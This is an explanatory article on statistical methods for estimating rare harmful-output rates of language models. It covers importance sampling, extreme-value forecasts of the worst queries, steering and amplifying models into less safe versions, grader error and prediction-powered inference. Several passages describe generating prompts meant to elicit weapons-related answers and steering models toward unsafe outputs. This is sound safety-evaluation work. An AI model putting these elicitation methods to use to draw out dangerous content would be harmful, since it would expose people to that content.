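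The researchers learned Q from such patterns. They drew variants, raised the probability of names and numbers that appeared in failures, and repeated this ten times. For one model and template, the resulting tests needed 156 times fewer inferences than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. For every other combination, the reduction was at most 17-fold. Even smaller reductions matter when failures are this rare, because measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million direct samples.

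A learned Q can give some inputs a tiny probability and thus a very large weight. To prevent this, the researchers drew a share λ of the tests from P itself, a technique called defensive sampling. Each input's probability under the mixture is then at least λ times its probability under P, so no weight can exceed 1/λ. For a chatbot, this would mean including random real conversations in the test.

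### Estimating weights with a classifier

A classifier that separates real inputs from synthetic ones also provides estimates of the importance weights. With R real and S synthetic training inputs, and f(x) as the estimated probability that x is real, the weight is

P(x)/Q(x) ≈ (S/R) · f(x) / (1 − f(x))

This works best where the training data contain many real and many synthetic examples. Suppose the evaluator has 5,000 of each, and conversations about overdoses make up 0.1 percent of real traffic and 10 percent of the synthetic set. The correct weight is 0.01, but the classifier must learn it from about five real examples. A count of five is consistent with a true average from 1.6 to 11.7, and so with a weight from 0.003 to 0.023.

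If a type of conversation makes up 0.01 percent of real use, there is a 61 percent chance that the training data contain no real example of it. A flexible classifier may then give these conversations a weight near zero, which removes their failures from the estimate. A less flexible one will base their weight on conversations that look similar. The method is therefore unreliable for rare types of conversation, where the evaluator most needs it.

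Differences unrelated to failures can also ruin the weights. If nearly all synthetic messages are polite and few real ones are, the classifier will give the polite messages weights close to zero, and the estimate will depend mostly on the few blunt synthetic messages. The evaluator can avoid this by giving the classifier only features that might affect the failure, such as the topic and whether material is missing. This is valid if real and synthetic inputs with the same features fail equally often.

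For a rare stratum, it is usually better to search a large log for examples and count them. The count gives one weight for the whole stratum, and the uncertainty of that weight is easy to state.

### How many tests the weights leave

Unequal weights make a test less informative, because a few results can dominate the average. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted tests would be worth as much:

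effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is now the importance weight of test i. Suppose an evaluator draws 99 percent of the tests from a suspicious 9.9 percent of traffic. Of 1,000 tests, 990 then have a weight of 0.1, and the other 10 have a weight of 90.1. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 81,190, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/81,190, or about 12. Each of the ten heavily weighted tests stands for 9 percent of traffic, and a single failure among them would raise the estimate by 9 percentage points.

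If the evaluator had drawn a tenth of the tests from random real traffic and the rest as before, the largest weight would have been about 9 and the effective sample size about 122. The 6,000 tests in the stratified example have a much higher effective sample size, about 2,440, because a third of them still cover common requests.

The effective sample size doesn't depend on where the failures are. If the model fails only in the suspicious part of traffic, the 990 tests there may measure the failure rate well even though the effective sample size is low. The effective sample size can also be misleadingly high. If the generator had written only suspicious inputs, all 1,000 weights would be equal and the effective sample size would be 1,000, although 90 percent of traffic had no tests. This gap could be detected by adding up the weights, since their sum should be close to the number of tests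 but would be only 100.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

So far, each test has counted only as a pass or a failure. Jones and colleagues get more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the behavior being tested for. They then use the highest probabilities in a small evaluation to forecast the highest probabilities in a larger deployment.

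Their method converts each elicitation probability e(x) to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln e(x))

The score rises with the probability but spreads out very small values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the share S(ψ) of queries above a high score ψ falls along a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S(ψ) ≈ a · ψ + b

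Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores. One in n queries then exceeds a score of −(ln n + b)/a, where a is negative. Each tenfold increase in queries therefore shrinks −ln e(x) for the worst query by the same factor. The table shows a made-up case in which it halves each time.

| Queries | −ln e(x) for the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.4 | 0.00015% |
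| 1,000 | 6.7 | 0.12% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.35 | 3.5% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.68 | 19% |

An evaluation of 1,000 queries would probably show no failures here, but according to the forecast, a deployment of 100,000 queries would include a query that often produces a failure.

The researchers tested such forecasts on deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the evaluation. Forecasts of the worst query for requests about dangerous substances were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the fit to the highest scores. An estimate that is too low can hide a real failure, whereas one that is too high causes false alarms or misdirects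 auditing effort (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026).

To limit computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence containing the dangerous fact. In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts predicted 75 percent of the cases in which the worst query passed an elicitation probability of 50 percent only in the larger set.

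Language models wrote all the queries. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about chemical and biological weapons or similar dangers. The prompts were meant to draw out the answer, and the researchers removed any that already contained the keyword. For a second set of experiments, on behavior such as seeking power, Claude wrote about 100,000 system prompts from combinations of 21 subject areas, 15 tones, and three levels each of detail and use of examples.

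The evaluation and the simulated deployment were random samples from the same set of machine-written prompts. The results therefore show that the method can predict a model's behavior on the next 100,000 prompts from the same generator. Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries follow the same distribution as the evaluation and did not study cases where the distributions differ. They note that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may put it to new uses.

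Such differences can make a forecast worthless. Suppose one in 1,000 real queries is of a kind that the generator never writes, and the target fails on half of these. A deployment of 10,000 queries would include about ten of them and almost certainly at least one failure, but the evaluation would not reveal it. Even if the generated queries follow the real distribution, the evaluation can miss a dangerous kind of query because it is rare. A kind that makes up 0.01 percent of queries has a 90 percent chance of not appearing among 1,000, and the fitted line will then describe only the other kinds. If the evaluator oversampled dangerous situations, the shares in the fit also need importance weights, or the forecast will be too high.

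### Small elicitation probabilities for one input

Three recent methods make small elicitation probabilities cheaper to measure by using a version of the model that fails more often.

Angell and colleagues, whose work appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, apply importance sampling to the answers instead of the inputs. They create a less safe version of the target by adding a steering vector to its internal activations. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations on unsafe and safe examples. They sample k answers yᵢ from the steered model and estimate

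e(x) ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ [p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)] · h(yᵢ)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the target and the steered model give to the answer, and h is 1 if the grader considers it harmful. If the target writes a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the steered model writes it half the time, each occurrence gets a weight of p/q = 0.0002. Unlike P(x)/Q(x), this ratio is easy to compute, because a language model assigns a probability to every word it writes.

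A strongly steered model may write harmful answers that the target model never would, which add nothing to the estimate. The researchers therefore mix the two models' word probabilities, or use the steered model for only the beginning of an answer and the target model for the rest. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Steering requires access to the model's weights.

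The second method, logit-path extrapolation, blends the target with a less safe variant in varying proportions. If α is the target's share, the blended model gives the next word u the probability

p_α(u) ∝ p_target(u)^α · p_unsafe(u)^(1 − α)

The evaluator measures the failure rate at several values of α where failures are common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to α = 1, which is the target. If the rates are 10, 1 and 0.1 percent at α = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the estimate for the target is 0.01 percent. This estimate can be wrong because the relationship may not stay linear up to α = 1. The less safe variant may also fail in different ways from the target. Suppose the target gives one kind of dangerous answer once in 100,000 times and another kind once in a million, and blending makes only the second more common. The extended line will then give an estimate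 of about one in a million, which misses the first kind and therefore most of the risk.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) combines elements of both methods. ALE requires two versions of a model, one from before and one from after the fine-tuning that made the failure rare. The amplification step reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the probability of each next word, and can continue past the earlier model until failures are common. On the amplification scale, −1 is the fine-tuned model, 0 is the earlier model, and positive values go past the earlier model.

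To locate a good place to measure, the researchers sample a few answers at each level of amplification and compute how far the output has moved from the earlier model's. This requires no grading. They choose the highest level before the failure rate appears to flatten out. In the estimation step, they grade one batch of 1,024 answers at that level. The batch gives the failure rate and also the slope of its logarithm, because the two models' word probabilities show how quickly each failing answer becomes less likely as amplification decreases. The average over the failing answers is the slope s, and the rate at another level β is

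rate(β) = rate(α*) · exp[(β − α*) · s]

where α* is the level of the batch. Their main example is a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B that should compare secret tokens in a way that does not leak information through timing. At a level of 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed. If the slope were 1.5, the fine-tuned model's failure rate would be 0.121 × exp(−5.5 × 1.5), or about 3 in 100,000.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared their estimates with direct counts for 41 combinations of model and coding task, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the count. The table also includes two versions of importance sampling. One reweights ALE's own batch. The other uses graded samples to choose the level of amplification, just as Angell and colleagues use them to choose their steered model. The table gives the typical error and the spread as factors, where 1 is perfect.

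| Method | Typical error, short expressions | Typical error, whole functions | Spread, whole functions | Graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE | 1.36 | 1.39 | 2.36 | 21,500 |
| Importance sampling, same batch | 1.35 | 1.30 | 6.25 | 21,500 |
| Importance sampling, level chosen with graded samples | 1.19 | 1.42 | 4.10 | 76,800 |

Importance sampling did well on short expressions, which can go wrong in only one way. Whole functions can fail in several ways, and amplification did not always reproduce the ones that mattered. For one combination of model and task, none of the failing programs from the direct count appeared in the amplified batch, and both versions of importance sampling gave estimates below 2 percent of the true rate. ALE's estimate for that combination was too high by a factor of only 1.3, but its estimates for two others were off by factors of five and eight. All the evidence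 comes from one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a related approach, using a function of the finished answer to steer sampling towards rare answers.

### Why better estimates don't repair the inputs

These methods estimate the elicitation probability e(x) for inputs the evaluator has already chosen. The failure rate also depends on P(x), and a more precise estimate of e(x) does not improve the estimate of P(x). If a set of prompts is five times as likely as real traffic to mention a danger openly, measuring every e(x) exactly will not change that.

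The estimated failure rate also depends on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, had a 5 × 10⁻¹² chance of answering harmfully when asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For the most harmful of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times as high. Both estimates may be accurate for their wordings, but the failure rate in use depends on how often people choose each wording. The researchers acknowledge using fixed sets of prompts likely to cause failures, and consider a model of how people write ordinary prompts an extremely valuable next step.

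They also suggest extending their method to conversations by adding a user simulator. Their formula's importance weights correct for the steered model's answers but not for the simulator's messages, so a simulator that reveals a crisis too readily would still distort the estimate.

Importance sampling can cover inputs as well, if there is a formula for their distribution. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), estimates how often a random input makes a small model produce a given next word. The researchers used eight input distributions in which each position in the text is independent of the others, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000, too low for direct sampling within the allowed budget, and importance sampling gave the best estimates. ARC suggests using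 the output of a generative model as the input distribution in future work. An evaluator could then compute a very precise failure rate for that generator's prompts, but it would reflect the rate in deployment only to the extent that the prompts resemble real traffic.

The methods are still useful once the inputs are sound. In the stratified example, most of the uncertainty came from common requests, for which real inputs are plentiful. If the target fails on ordinary emails once in a million answers, measuring e(x) on a few hundred real emails would reveal that rate much sooner than grading one answer to each of several million emails.

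### Errors by the grader

A grader that is right 99.9 percent of the time is too inaccurate to measure the rate of rare failures. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses and the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. Among 100,000 responses, it will flag about 100 harmless ones and one failure, so the measured rate will be about 100 times the true rate.

If c is the share of real failures that the grader catches, f its false-positive rate and r the true failure rate, then

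flagged share = r · c + (1 − r) · f

which the evaluator can solve for r:

r = (flagged share − f) / (c − f)

This correction works well for common failures, but for rare ones it requires an extremely precise value of f. To estimate a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within half its value, the evaluator would have to know f to within 5 in a million, which takes more than 150 million responses known to be harmless.

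It takes far less work to have people or a more careful second grader read every response the first grader flags, which is only about 101 in 100,000. If the second grader also makes one false alarm in 1,000 and its mistakes are unrelated to the first grader's, only about one false alarm per million responses remains. But two models from the same family may make the same mistakes, and then the second reading removes few of the false alarms.

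A second reading of the flagged responses doesn't recover failures that the first grader missed. Checking random unflagged responses is impractical at these rates, because finding no missed failures in 10,000 of them would show only that misses are rarer than about 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the failure rate in question. The evaluator can instead insert known failures among the responses and count how many the grader catches. This overestimates the share of failures the grader catches if the known failures are more obvious than the unknown ones.

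In the stratified example, the grader flagged two failures in 2,000 tests of less common requests. A grader with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would flag two on average even if the target never failed. If both were false positives, the estimated failure rate would fall from 1.2 to 0.2 per 10,000. The 40 failures in the rare situation are far too many to be explained by false positives at that rate. False positives do more damage when tests have large importance weights. A single one among the ten heavily weighted tests described above would add 9 percentage points to the estimate.

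### Combining real labels with synthetic results

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trustworthy labels. Here, the predictions come from synthetic tests. For each real conversation x, let g(x) be the failure rate that the synthetic tests gave for its stratum. The evaluator can look this up for N logged conversations without running the target on any of them. For a further random sample of n real conversations, the evaluator runs the target and has people label the responses, with yᵢ = 1 for a failure. The estimate is

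estimate = (1/N) · Σⱼ g(xⱼ) + (1/n) · Σᵢ [yᵢ − g(xᵢ)]

The first term is the stratified estimate from the synthetic tests. The second is the average amount by which those tests were wrong on the labeled conversations. If the synthetic tests make failures look too common, the first term is too high and the second is negative by the same amount on average. Their sum is therefore unbiased however poor the generator is, provided the labels are correct and the labeled conversations are a random sample of the traffic.

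Suppose the target invents missing answer options in 60 percent of synthetic quiz questions and makes a similar mistake on 0.2 percent of other synthetic prompts. Quiz questions make up 5 percent of a large log, so the first term is 3.19 percent. The evaluator then labels 1,000 real conversations, which happen to include 60 quiz questions instead of the expected 50. The target fails on 30 of these and on 4 of the other 940, a rate of 3.4 percent. For the same 1,000 conversations, the synthetic tests predicted 3.79 percent. The combined estimate is

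3.19 + (3.40 − 3.79) = 2.80 percent

The labels correct the generator's exaggerated failure rate for quiz questions, and the log corrects the excess of quiz questions in the labeled sample. The standard error is about 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.57 for the labels alone, so the synthetic tests reduced it as much as nearly 700 additional labels would have. They would not have reduced it if g(x) did not help predict which conversations fail.

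The same formula can correct for a grader's errors. The predictions are then the grader's verdicts on many real responses, and people label a random sample of those responses.

For rare failures, the number of labeled conversations limits how well the synthetic results can be corrected. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 labeled conversations has a 99 percent chance of containing no failure. Its standard error is at least about 1 in 10,000, ten times the failure rate, so the correction would be mostly noise. The evaluator can reduce this noise by labeling more real conversations from the strata where failures are likely and weighting them accordingly, but that again requires finding such conversations in the logs. If there are none, prediction-powered inference cannot correct the synthetic results.

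### What to report

A reader can't judge a figure such as 1.2 per 10,000 without knowing how the evaluator arrived at it. The table lists what a report should state, with the stratified example where it applies.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Scope | The product, the period, whether the rate is per conversation or per response, and which traffic the logs leave out |
| Traffic shares | For each stratum, whether the share comes from a count or an assumption, and how the estimate changes with it (from 1.0 to 3.0 per 10,000 if the rare share is off by a factor of ten) |
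| Results | Tests and failures in each stratum, including those without failures |
| Estimate and limit | 1.2 per 10,000, with an upper limit of 22.5 that comes mainly from common requests |
| Untested traffic | The share of traffic for which there were no test inputs |
| Weights | The effective sample size (about 2,440 of 6,000) and the largest weight (2.7) |
| Generator | The model, seeds and filters, how often it refused in each stratum, and the rate with a second generator |
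| Agreement with real traffic | The ratio of synthetic to real failure rates for failures common enough to compare |
| Grader | Its false-positive and miss rates, how the evaluator measured them, and how many flagged responses people read |
| Timing | When the evaluator fixed the sampling rule and the forecast, and whether this was before the release |

If a traffic share is an assumption, the report should state it in the same sentence as the failure rate, as in "1.2 per 10,000 if the rare situation makes up 0.1 percent of conversations". If the evaluator has no basis for assuming a share, the report should give only the failure rate within that stratum, which is 2 percent in the example.
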